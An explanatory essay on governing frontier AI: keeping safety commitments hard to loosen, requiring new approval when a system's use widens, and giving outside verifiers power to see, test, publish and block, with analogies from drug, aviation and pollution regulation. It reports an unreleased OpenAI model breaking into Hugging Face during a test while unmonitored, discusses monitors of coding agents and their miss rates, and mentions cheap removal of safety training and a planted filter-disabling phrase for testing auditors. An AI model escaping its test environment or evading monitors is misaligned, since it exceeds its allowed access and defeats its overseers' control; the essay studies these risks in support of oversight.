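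On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced another rewrite. Its Astra model was close to the Critical level for cyberattacks, and another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the escaped model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that affected projects would stay stopped for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements.

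OpenAI tightened its practice before it had finished rewriting its rules. It was still using its April 2025 framework when it rated Astra as Critical on September 1, and it appears not to have published a replacement since. Tightening practice first was right in an emergency, but a company that can do so in a day can loosen it just as quickly. The staff who enforce the rules also matter. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes.

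### Making a commitment costly to loosen

Loosening a framework is easy. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees. The company has to publish the new version, with a list of differences, by the day it takes effect. California law requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of the change. The law also penalizes developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives a developer that is about to break a rule a reason to change the rule first.

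A notice period would make requirements harder to loosen. If Anthropic had been required to give the public 90 days' notice before weakening a rule, its May 2025 change could not have applied to Claude Opus 4 at release. The company would have had to protect the model against sophisticated insiders, delay it, or openly break the policy. Ninety days would also give employees and outside experts time to find mistakes in the company's reasons. Requiring only that the reasons be published would do less, since Anthropic explained version 3.0 at length and still dropped the promise.

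Requiring outside consent to loosen a policy goes further. Anthropic's trustees must already approve its choice of outside reviewers. They and the board must also approve any risk report that relies heavily on comparisons with other developers' systems. But Anthropic only has to consult the trustees before weakening the policy. One amendment could give them a veto over such changes. The veto would work only if the trustees were willing to use it against a company under commercial pressure, and if nobody could remove it without their consent.

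A developer can also put a safeguard into its contracts. A hospital that buys a coding agent could require that the monitor always catch at least as much as it did at signing, and could cancel or claim damages if it caught less. But the hospital and the developer could later agree to change the contract to allow a cheaper monitor, even though the patients whose records are at risk might object. Conservation law addresses this problem by letting a landowner who promises never to build on a meadow give a land trust the right to enforce the promise, which also binds later owners. A developer could similarly give an independent body the right to enforce a few of its most important safeguards.

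A statute is usually the hardest of these to undo, and it can bind every developer within its reach. This largely addresses Anthropic's reason for dropping its 2023 promise, except for rivals abroad. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for legislation and describes Anthropic's own measures as first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time". One of these measures is a waiting period before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports a 14-day wait, compared with the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends in general, and says Anthropic may lengthen it.

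Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. The wait would still be more useful if it rose to 30 and then 60 days on set dates, and if Anthropic couldn't shorten it without its trustees' consent. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban superintelligent AI, told Amodei that blog posts are nice but "Laws are better", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). He is right that laws are more binding, though a bad law can take years to repeal.

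### Leaving room to correct mistakes

Some of the rules that developers dropped were mistakes. A three-month testing deadline that produces hurried tests may be worse than a six-month one, and a threshold that triggers expensive precautions for a harmless model wastes money that could pay for better safeguards. If developers could never correct such rules, they would write vaguer and weaker ones. This is the best argument against a strict ratchet, and it applies most strongly to voluntary frameworks, which a company can decline to write.

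The Clean Water Act's exceptions are a good model, apart from the one for expansion. A developer could loosen a rule if it showed that the rule rested on a technical mistake or that new evidence had undermined it, the total risk stayed below a fixed limit, and an outside body agreed. The looser rule would apply only to models whose training began after the decision, so that no company could rewrite a threshold to let its next product through. In an emergency, the developer could get a temporary waiver, which would expire unless the outside body renewed it.

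A new rule could also have a trial year before it becomes hard to loosen. Anthropic revised its threshold for AI-driven progress twice in the five months after version 3.0, and it might have settled on a better definition sooner if it had first tested several on past data. After the trial, the required result should be hard to loosen, but the developer should still be able to change how it achieves that result. For example, if OpenAI finds a monitor that catches just as much using 5 percent more computing power instead of 20, it should be free to switch.

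## Requiring new approval before a system's use is widened

A company can follow all its original rules and still lose a safety gain by using the system for more. After the company let the coding agent change live systems overnight, the monitor still caught 90 percent of harmful actions, but five times as many got through. It would have helped to limit the original approval to work on test copies with an engineer on duty, and to require a new approval for anything else. A ban on loosening the rules would not have helped, because the company loosened none of them.

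A system's *operating scope* is the set of uses, users, permissions and conditions for which someone has judged it safe. Approval should cover a specified scope, and adding a safeguard should not automatically widen it. A company that installs a better monitor can offer it as evidence when applying for a wider scope. Until the reviewer agrees, the system keeps doing the same work as before, so wider use does not offset the safety gained from the monitor.

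### Safety cases and their scope

Engineers often set out such a judgment in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the *objectives*, or how safe the system has to be; the *arguments* that it is that safe; the *evidence* for those arguments; and the *scope*, or the conditions under which the arguments hold. The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

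In one sketch of a safety case for an imaginary model, the objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event killing at least 1,000 people below 1 in 10 million a year. Anyone with a free account may use the model, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to the staff. The case includes buffers for further training and for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and *scaffolding*, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. Once the model exceeds those buffers, the developer has to write a new case.

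The sketch is only an illustration, but it puts no limit on the number of users, and a real safety case could easily have the same gap. If ten times as many people open free accounts, the yearly chance of a disaster through misuse could rise about tenfold while the model stays the same, and nothing would trigger a new case. A buffer for growth would fix this, for example by requiring a new case once monthly use reaches twice the level the developer had assumed.

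Industries such as energy and transport adopted safety cases after accidents in the 1960s to 1980s, because companies that merely followed design rules had not looked hard at the dangers of their own systems. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that little empirical evidence shows safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. In one notorious failure, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refueling in the air, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's recent safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe anyway. An AI developer with a popular product could easily make the same assumption.

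### New uses for drugs and medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for particular *indications*, meaning the conditions and patients it is for. A company that wants to add an indication runs trials for the new use and submits the results, and the FDA normally aims to decide within ten months. The FDA gives some weight to the drug's safety record in its old use, but the company still has to show that the drug works in the new one.

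However, the FDA does not regulate how doctors prescribe, so a doctor can use an approved drug *off-label*, for a use the FDA has never reviewed. David Radley and colleagues estimated in 2006 that about a fifth of US prescriptions for common drugs were off-label, and that about three-quarters of that use had little or no scientific support. In a 2016 study of patients in Quebec, Tewodros Eguale and colleagues found that side effects were 44 percent more frequent in off-label use than in approved use, but about equally frequent when strong evidence supported the off-label use. Doctors may give unproven treatments to sicker patients, which could explain some of the difference. Still, it seems that the main danger is a lack of evidence, and that a good approval system should make it quick to add a use once the evidence exists.

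Makers of AI medical devices want to update their software often. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. A company whose software finds strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it for another brand of scanner, provided it still catches 95 percent of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another application. The company can't use the plan to add tumor detection, because that would be a new intended use.

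### The 737 MAX

Aircraft makers can modify an approved design without certifying the whole aircraft again. Under the US changed-product rule, the maker identifies the change and the parts of the aircraft it affects. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then decides whether the change is significant, taking earlier relevant changes into account. If it is, the affected parts generally have to meet current standards instead of those that applied to the original design. The maker can get an exception where meeting current standards would be impractical or add little safety.

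In 2017 the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX as a modified version of the 737, which was first approved in 1967. The MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual high-speed maneuvers. It acted only when sensors showed both a steep nose angle and a high g-force, and it moved the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also act repeatedly, and it relied on a single sensor for the nose angle.

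The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation reported in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents to the FAA detailing this change. The FAA's flight test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they did not. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, MCAS responded to false sensor readings by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

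MCAS kept its name while its authority grew about fourfold, so an engineer who remembered reviewing it might have reviewed a much weaker version. The same could happen with an AI agent's permission to "edit customer records", which might at first be used to correct a postal address and later to rewrite a database. An approval should therefore state how much the agent may change, how often, and under what conditions. Removing a condition also counts as widening the system's use, as when Boeing removed the g-force requirement.

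### Longer ocean flights for twin-engine airliners

Aviation also has an example of a system whose use was widened safely. From 1953, US rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport, at the speed they could fly on one engine. As jet engines became far more reliable, the FAA extended the limit in stages, on condition that engines of each type rarely shut down in flight.

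| Stage | Longest flight to an airport on one engine | Target: shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Rough chance of losing both engines on an eight-hour flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1985 | 120 minutes | 0.05 | 8 in 100 million |
| From 1988 | 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1.9 in 100 million |
| From 2007 | Over 180 minutes, for example 330 | 0.01 | 0.9 in 100 million |

The last column assumes that the engines just meet the target, that they fail independently, and that every diversion takes the maximum time. In the 1985 row, the chance that one of the two engines shuts down over eight hours is 0.08 percent. The chance that the other then fails during the two-hour diversion is 0.01 percent. Multiplying these gives an 8 in 100 million chance of losing both engines.

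If the shutdown rate had fallen to 0.02 while the limit stayed at 120 minutes, the chance would have been 1.3 in 100 million. The longer limit therefore used up only about 10 percent of the expected gain per flight. The total chance also depends on the number of flights, and making more than four times as many would have canceled the gain between the 1985 and 1988 stages.

Airlines also had to qualify for the longer limits. They normally needed about a year's experience with an aircraft and its engines before they could fly the 120-minute routes, and another year on those routes before moving to 180 minutes. Boeing later sped this up with an unusually extensive program of ground and flight tests, which got its 777 a 180-minute approval when the plane entered service in 1995.

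A low engine shutdown rate doesn't rule out a single mistake that disables both engines. In 2001 an Air Transat A330 ran out of fuel over the Atlantic after mechanics fitted mismatched parts that caused a leak. The pilots glided to the Azores and everyone survived. Airlines flying these routes therefore also have to follow special maintenance rules, such as limits on letting one mechanic do the same work on both engines.

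### What counts as a widening

An AI approval needs the same precision. For the coding agent, it might look like this.

| | Approved scope | Needs a new approval |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 50 software companies | Hospitals, or more than 60 companies |
| Permissions | Changing test copies | Changing live systems |
| Autonomy | An engineer reads each action first | Working alone overnight |
| Tools | Code editor and test server | Email, web browser or payroll system |
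| Scale | 100,000 tasks a month | More than 120,000 |
| Capability | A named version of the model | A new model, or a large jump on agreed tests |

The autonomy row is the hardest to enforce because the engineer may stay on duty but stop reading. The company could occasionally insert a harmless fake mistake to see whether the engineer catches it. If the engineer starts missing most of these, the agent is already working outside its scope, even though nobody has changed a setting.

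A company could also stay just below each limit. If it signs up 15 percent more customers, each customer assigns 15 percent more tasks, and each task involves 15 percent more harmful attempts, the total number of harmful attempts rises by 52 percent. The reviewer should therefore compare the system with the last approved scope and assess the combined effect of all changes since then. In its guidance, the FDA likewise tells device makers to compare a modified device with the last version the agency cleared. The company could keep a running estimate of yearly harm and apply for a new approval once the estimate has risen by 20 percent.

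Risk can still increase gradually through repeated approvals if each one relies only on similarity to the previous version. Makers of many medical devices can get clearance by showing that a device is substantially equivalent to an earlier one. Brent Ardaugh and colleagues traced the clearance of one metal hip implant through 95 earlier devices, going back more than five decades. The maker recalled the implant in 2010 because too many patients needed another operation. An AI developer should have to justify a system's total risk at each approval and produce a full new safety case every few years.

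The evidence for approving a wider use should come from conditions like those the system would face in that use. Before the coding agent gets access to live systems, the company could run it in *shadow mode*, where the agent proposes actions on real work but nobody carries them out. That would show how often the monitor catches harmful proposals, though not how the agent behaves once its actions have consequences. Approval to read a customer's records might require only a few weeks of such evidence, while approval to delete them might require much more.

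The person who decides whether to approve the wider use should be able to see the whole change and shouldn't lose a bonus for saying no. For the most dangerous systems, someone outside the company should also check the evidence.

### How OpenAI approves wider use

Since the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, OpenAI has built up a similar approval process. Its November account of managing risk divides a model's life into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on that account, models in training have no live internet access. Once OpenAI deploys a model internally, employees can connect it to the internet, Slack, code repositories and company infrastructure. Internal deployment therefore widens the model's use a great deal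 before any customer has used it, so it makes sense to review that step separately.

Three stages are still too few to catch every expansion in use. A model that ten employees use to write code and one that thousands use to run company infrastructure are both in internal deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", including after release. The framework would be stronger if it also specified how much growth in use requires a new assessment.

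OpenAI has sometimes, in effect, replaced an overly broad approval with case-by-case ones. After the Hugging Face breach, it stopped models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then restored a more limited way to run code and assessed each workload before it could resume, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports. The strictest controls applied to Astra and other work involving cyberattacks.

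In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment. They therefore wouldn't stop a company from training a model carefully and then giving it too much access.

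According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), by November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research workload in which a model acts as an agent. Either OpenAI improved its safety cases very quickly, or it now uses the term for something less demanding than its ideal. Its enforcement method is promising, though. Each job gets an ID from a central system called Control Room, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room before producing more output. If OpenAI attached the approved limits to that ID, the software could also block requests for tools or data that the safety case doesn't cover.

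There is less agreement on who can refuse approval. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, company leaders in the Safety Advisory Group recommend safeguards, but top management can reject their advice, with oversight from a board committee. The September guidelines list the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist as approvers for training. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wants the board and ordinary technical staff to have vetoes too, so that the power isn't limited to one level of management. He thinks that even full compliance would fall short of a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. His proposal would help most when executives favor a launch but engineers know something is wrong.

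### Restricted access to Astra's cyber functions

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September with different levels of access for different users. The model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step, which is why OpenAI placed it at the Critical level. The public version refuses advanced requests for this work, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. Limiting access this way is better than approving or rejecting the model for everyone, because most customers can use it for ordinary work while OpenAI learns how a few professionals use the dangerous functions.

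In November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a specialized model trained to stay within the scope that a security researcher sets. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, OpenAI first released it to a limited number of customers in a program for people who test defenses by attacking them. OpenAI tightened its identity checks and added monitoring for misbehavior. But the company says the model is better than Astra at most cyber tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse. Because OpenAI added safeguards and capability at the same time, it is hard to tell whether the total risk fell, so OpenAI was right to keep the group of users small. Widening access should now depend on how often the model leaves its assigned scope in real work, and OpenAI would do well to publish that rate before it admits more customers.

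### When someone else modifies the model

Even if a developer keeps its model within the approved scope, another company may change it into something the developer never tested. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) calls anyone who modifies another company's model a *downstream developer*. Modifications such as further training or added tools can make the model more capable or weaken its safeguards, sometimes by accident. The downstream developer may know too little about the original model to judge the risk, and the original developer can't foresee every modification.

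One proposal would put most of the duty on the original developer, which can restrict what others may change. Governments would add rules for particular downstream developers whose changes could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This seems sensible for a model that runs on its developer's servers, because the developer can test a modified version before letting anyone use it. It works much less well if the developer has published the model's files, since anyone can then modify a copy without the developer's knowledge.

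The EU already has rules for some of these cases. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on the duties of a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. In 2023, for example, researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. A better test would also depend on whether the modified model still refuses dangerous requests and whether it has gained new abilities.

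For high-risk systems, the AI Act will require a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which includes a change of intended purpose. Like the FDA, it exempts some changes that the provider planned and had assessed at the start. However, it isn't clear that a company needs a new assessment if it signs up ten times as many users for the same purpose.

### Granting part of the scope first

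Suppose the coding agent's company is permitted to let at most 20 harmful actions a year get through. The monitor catches 90 percent in tests, so the company could argue for a scope of use that would lead to 200 attempts a year, twice as many as before. But the monitor may do worse on real work. If it catches only 80 percent, 40 actions will get through.

A cautious reviewer would plan for an 80 percent catch rate and leave the agent at its original 100 attempts for the first year. Auditors would then check what the monitor had let through.

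- If 10 harmful actions got through, the reviewer can be 95 percent confident that the monitor misses no more than about 16 percent. That justifies roughly 120 attempts in the second year.
- If about 12 more get through in the second year, the combined figures justify roughly 140.
- If 20 got through in the first year, the miss rate could be as high as 28 percent, and the scope should *shrink* to about 70 attempts.

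Under this rule, a new safeguard doesn't immediately let the company expand the system's use. The company also has a reason to pay for good audits, because better data let it expand sooner. It can't set the number of attempts directly, so it has to limit them through the number of customers and the tasks and permissions it allows, and correct its estimate as audit results come in.

The reviewer can also make the wider scope depend on the safeguard continuing to work. If the agent may change live systems only because a monitor checks its actions, it should lose that permission whenever the monitor is down. For example, OpenAI's research models can't produce any more output if Control Room becomes unavailable. The company should also widen one thing at a time where it can. If it adds hospitals, overnight work and a new model in the same month and harmful actions double, nobody will know which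 change to reverse.

### Delay

These requirements take time to meet. Collecting a year of field data is reasonable for an airliner that will fly for decades, but an AI company may replace its model before the year is over. Delay can also reduce safety. The Vanguard USA reports that some security researchers complain that OpenAI's limits on its program for defenders put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can use freely available models with the safeguards removed.

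This objection is strong when the people waiting would use the system to protect others. Letting a small group do the protective work for everyone is part of the answer. During its preview of GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI reported at least 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and prepared patches for 948 potential problems in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Firefox users benefited without getting access to the model. This approach doesn't help a hospital with its own unusual software, so verified defenders should have a fast route to approval.

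Developers can also shorten the wait by agreeing on the tests beforehand, as makers of medical devices do, or by testing more heavily before release, as Boeing did with the 777. A widely used AI product may carry out more tasks in a day than an airline makes flights in a year, so evidence about common mistakes can arrive quickly. Evidence about slow or rare harms will take longer, and a first month without incidents is almost no evidence about the danger of biological weapons. OpenAI accepts that its reviews slow down releases, and the delay seems justified for its most dangerous models.

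### General-purpose models

A drug has a few approved uses, but people use a chatbot for everything from recipes to tax returns, and no reviewer could approve each use separately. The approved scope of a general-purpose model therefore has to be defined mainly by who can use it, what it can access and what it must refuse. Buhl and colleagues explicitly allow a safety case to cover open-ended use by large numbers of people.

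Requiring new approval only when a system gains access or permissions will miss some dangerous uses. A lonely teenager may start treating a homework assistant as a therapist, with the same account and the same permissions. Drug companies have little control over off-label prescribing, but a developer that runs the model on its own servers can look for new patterns of use, subject to privacy limits, and review any that grow large or look harmful. It could then add protections or block the use until it has better evidence that the use is safe.

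### Approval as an entitlement

Companies may come to feel entitled to an approved scope and expand the system's use until they fill it. The problem gets worse once customers depend on the system. A hospital that has replaced its night staff with an agent will object if the developer withdraws the agent's permissions, and the withdrawal may put patients at risk.

But regulators have taken approvals back. In 2008 the FDA provisionally approved the cancer drug Avastin for advanced breast cancer. Later trials did not confirm a worthwhile benefit, and in 2011 the agency revoked that approval over the maker's objections but left the drug's other approved uses in place. In 2018 the FAA cut the diversion limit for some Boeing 787s from 330 minutes to 140 because compressor blades in their Rolls-Royce engines were cracking. If one engine had failed, the other would have had to run at higher thrust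 for hours and might have failed too. Airlines had to change their routes, but they could keep flying the aircraft.

Both regulators could withdraw part of an approval without banning the product, which made the decision easier. AI approvals should allow this too. Each approval for wider use could expire after a year unless the developer uses field data to show that the wider use is still safe. Regulators could also require customers in critical services to keep a working fallback, such as staff who can take over at night.

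## Giving outsiders the power to verify and to stop

Suppose the company with the coding agent may let at most 20 harmful actions through a year, and it decides for itself how much work the agent can take on. It tests its monitor on five sets of tasks and gets catch rates of 82, 86, 90, 93 and 95 percent. At 82 percent it can allow about 110 harmful attempts a year, and at 95 percent, 400. The sales team would prefer 400 because the agent could take on more work, and an engineer could sincerely argue that the fifth set of tasks was the most realistic. If the company plans for 400 attempts and the monitor actually catches 85 percent, 60 harmful actions will get through, three times the limit.

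Nobody in this example lied, but the company that profits from wider use also judges whether the monitor makes wider use safe, so it will tend to settle doubtful cases in favor of expansion. Risk ceilings and approval rules constrain a developer much less when it decides for itself whether it has met them. Regulators sometimes delegate that decision to the company, as the FAA does when it lets Boeing employees do part of its certification work.

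### Four powers

An outside verifier can have the power to *see*, *test*, *publish* and *block*. The power to see the company's logs and release plans lets the verifier learn that harmful attempts have risen from 100 a year to 500. The power to test lets it attack the monitor with tasks of its own choosing and find out how many the monitor catches. The power to publish lets it warn hospitals about the result without asking the company. The power to block lets it keep the company from selling the agent to hospitals until the monitor improves.

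A verifier that can publish but not test can only repeat the company's figures. A regulator with the power to block won't know when to use it unless it can also see what the company is doing. But the same body doesn't need to hold all four powers. In the Indian state of Gujarat, for example, private auditors measure factory pollution and a regulator punishes violators.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

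In 1996 Gujarat's High Court required highly polluting plants to have private auditors measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state's pollution control board. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for filing a false report. They also couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

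Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the board on 473 plants. About half of the plants kept the old system. For the others, which the researchers picked at random, they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees (about $900), which was enough to cover the work.
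- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The repeat readings showed how inaccurate audits were under the old system. For soot and other airborne particles, auditors had reported that 93 percent of plants met the legal limit, with 73 percent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. In the repeat readings, 19 percent of plants fell in that range and 59 percent exceeded the limit. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably never took all the measurements.

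Auditors were much more honest under the new system. Across all pollutants, the share of readings that falsely showed a plant within the limit fell from about 29 percent to about 5 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so it is unlikely that the new system simply attracted better auditors.

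About six months after the last audits, the plants with the new system also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the four researchers' own research network, puts the drop at 28 percent. The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

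Duflo and colleagues checked whether plants had offset their cleaner wastewater by discharging more of it. The volume hadn't changed, so total water pollution fell. An AI auditor who checks only a monitor's catch rate would miss the equivalent offset.

Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. This is probably because the board kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. It used those penalties often enough to make them credible, cutting off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment. Honest auditors would presumably have achieved much less if the regulator had ignored their reports.

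The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most, but there are some hints. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began. Auditors whose work had recently been rechecked at an old-system plant also became more accurate at such plants, although nobody had told them to expect checks there.

According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, the board approved the reforms in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who inspects a plant.

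AI is harder to audit than pollution. No instrument measures the chance that a model will help someone build a biological weapon, whereas an engineer can measure soot twice with the same instrument. There are also too few AI developers for a regulator to spot a suspicious cluster of results just below a limit. A regulator cannot tell from a single result just short of a threshold, like the speedup METR calculated for Anthropic, whether anyone skewed the inputs. AI regulators therefore need repeat checks even more than Gujarat's pollution regulator did.

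### Who picks and pays the verifier

Illinois was the first US state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Its law, SB 315, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. California's SB 813 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) has a similar ban on payment that depends on the result but doesn't require anyone to hire an auditor.

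Both laws let the developer choose and pay its auditor, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system. Banning fees that depend on the audit's findings removes the most direct pressure, but the auditor still wants to be hired again. An auditor that earns $3 million a year from a developer knows that a harsh report may lose it the contract.

Repeat checks alone may not stop auditors from lying to keep a client. Suppose an auditor keeps a $3 million contract by filing a false report, and a second team catches one false report in five. Lying then pays unless getting caught costs the auditor more than $15 million. If a regulator assigns the auditors, a false report no longer wins any business, so a much smaller penalty is enough to deter lying. Duflo and colleagues likewise argue that repeat checks are a weak incentive if a reputation for leniency still helps an auditor get hired.

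Illinois could fairly easily move to central payment of auditors, since developers already have to pay a share of the state agency's administrative costs. The agency could add audit fees to that bill and choose each auditor at random from a list of qualified firms, leaving out any with a conflict of interest.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a slower route. At first, government staff would examine every developer. If enough good private verifiers emerged, each developer would choose one for each type of risk, and the government would eventually assign a second. A lenient verifier would then risk having a stricter one contradict it.

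### How much the verifier can see

According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), the Illinois auditor is entitled, under security protocols, to the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted ones. These should include the records most useful for detecting an offset, such as the number of customers, the agent's permissions, and a count of blocked and unblocked actions. A developer may dispute what is "reasonably necessary", so it would help if the regulator listed these records in advance.

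The verifier also needs to test the model itself. ARI points out that tests can show that a model has crossed a capability threshold and the developer has not responded, while inspecting records can show that the developer never ran the tests it promised. An auditor who does only one could miss the failure that the other would catch.

Audits are also more reliable when developers can't predict which days will be examined. Plants in Gujarat knew the dates of their audits, so they could switch on their pollution filters for the day. An AI developer could similarly put extra engineers on duty for the week of an audit. To avoid this, the auditor could examine the agent's logs from randomly chosen days in the past year, provided the developer can't edit them.

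An audit of one version of one model quickly goes out of date. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that developers already adjust their models almost weekly, and he recommends regulating the company as a whole. This would also cover models that the company uses only internally. It would help preserve safety gains too, because an auditor who looks at the whole company can notice if it has cut its backups to pay for a monitor.

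### Checking the verifier

Starting in 2029, California's AB 1405, which the governor signed together with SB 813, allows only registered auditors to conduct the audits it covers. Auditors must keep their records for ten years, and anyone can report an auditor for misconduct, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules. These provisions would help an investigator after a complaint, but the law doesn't require anyone to repeat an auditor's tests. Under the ARI blueprint, government examiners would always do some of the examinations themselves, which would let them reproduce a private verifier's work.

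For common failures, an AI regulator could copy Gujarat's audit system directly. A second team would recheck a fifth of the logged actions that the auditor had classified as harmless, without the auditor knowing which ones. The auditor's pay should depend on how closely its results match the second team's, because a bonus for each fault found would encourage auditors to exaggerate.

Rare dangers are harder because the second team may find nothing either. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could have a known weakness, such as a phrase that switches off the biology filter, planted in a test copy of a model and see whether the verifier finds it. A verifier who misses most of the planted weaknesses has probably missed real ones too.

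### Publishing the result

In Illinois, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The state agency and the attorney general also get the redacted copy. The developer must keep the full version, but a regulator who doesn't know what is missing may not know to ask for it. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report to the developer and doesn't provide for publication. SB 813 requires recognized verifiers to report to the state every year on their methods, funding and conflicts of interest, so the public could learn about a verifier without learning what it found.

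Some details are best kept secret, because a published report on how to get past a biology filter would help people who want to misuse the model. But the verifier could send the full report to the regulator and publish a short verdict that the developer has no right to edit. The verdict on the coding agent might read: "The monitor caught 85 percent of harmful actions. The company's release plan assumed 95 percent. Harmful attempts have risen fivefold since the last audit." None of this would help an attacker much, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the agent would want to know it.

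The verdict should also list anything the verifier asked for and didn't get. AB 1405 already requires auditors to describe material gaps in their evidence and access, but only to the developer, which presumably already knows about them.

### After a failed audit

A developer that breaks its own safety framework in Illinois can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the audit rule covers, $3 million is 0.6 percent of a year's revenue. A developer could earn more than that by launching a product a week early. The penalties may still hurt a company's reputation, but they are too small to outweigh a profitable expansion.

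ARI would let the government halt dangerous development or recall a model in an emergency. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. These limits are sensible for such a drastic power, but the power wouldn't stop a gradual offset. A company that let harmful attempts grow from 100 to 500 over a year would probably never cause an emergency.

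When a company expands gradually, it is better to make each expansion wait for the audit. If the monitor fails, the company would lose the most recent addition to its approved scope, such as overnight work. This puts the burden of delay on the party that can fix the problem, and the verifier doesn't have to prove that a disaster is coming. ARI similarly proposes that when people dispute whether a safeguard is adequate, the developer should pause until they settle the dispute.

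Governments can also block models without much verification. ARI claims that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, this may have delayed some dangerous releases, but a developer can't build safeguards to meet a standard it doesn't know, and may put its effort into lobbying officials instead.

### What the current arrangements provide

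| Arrangement | See | Test | Publish | Block | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
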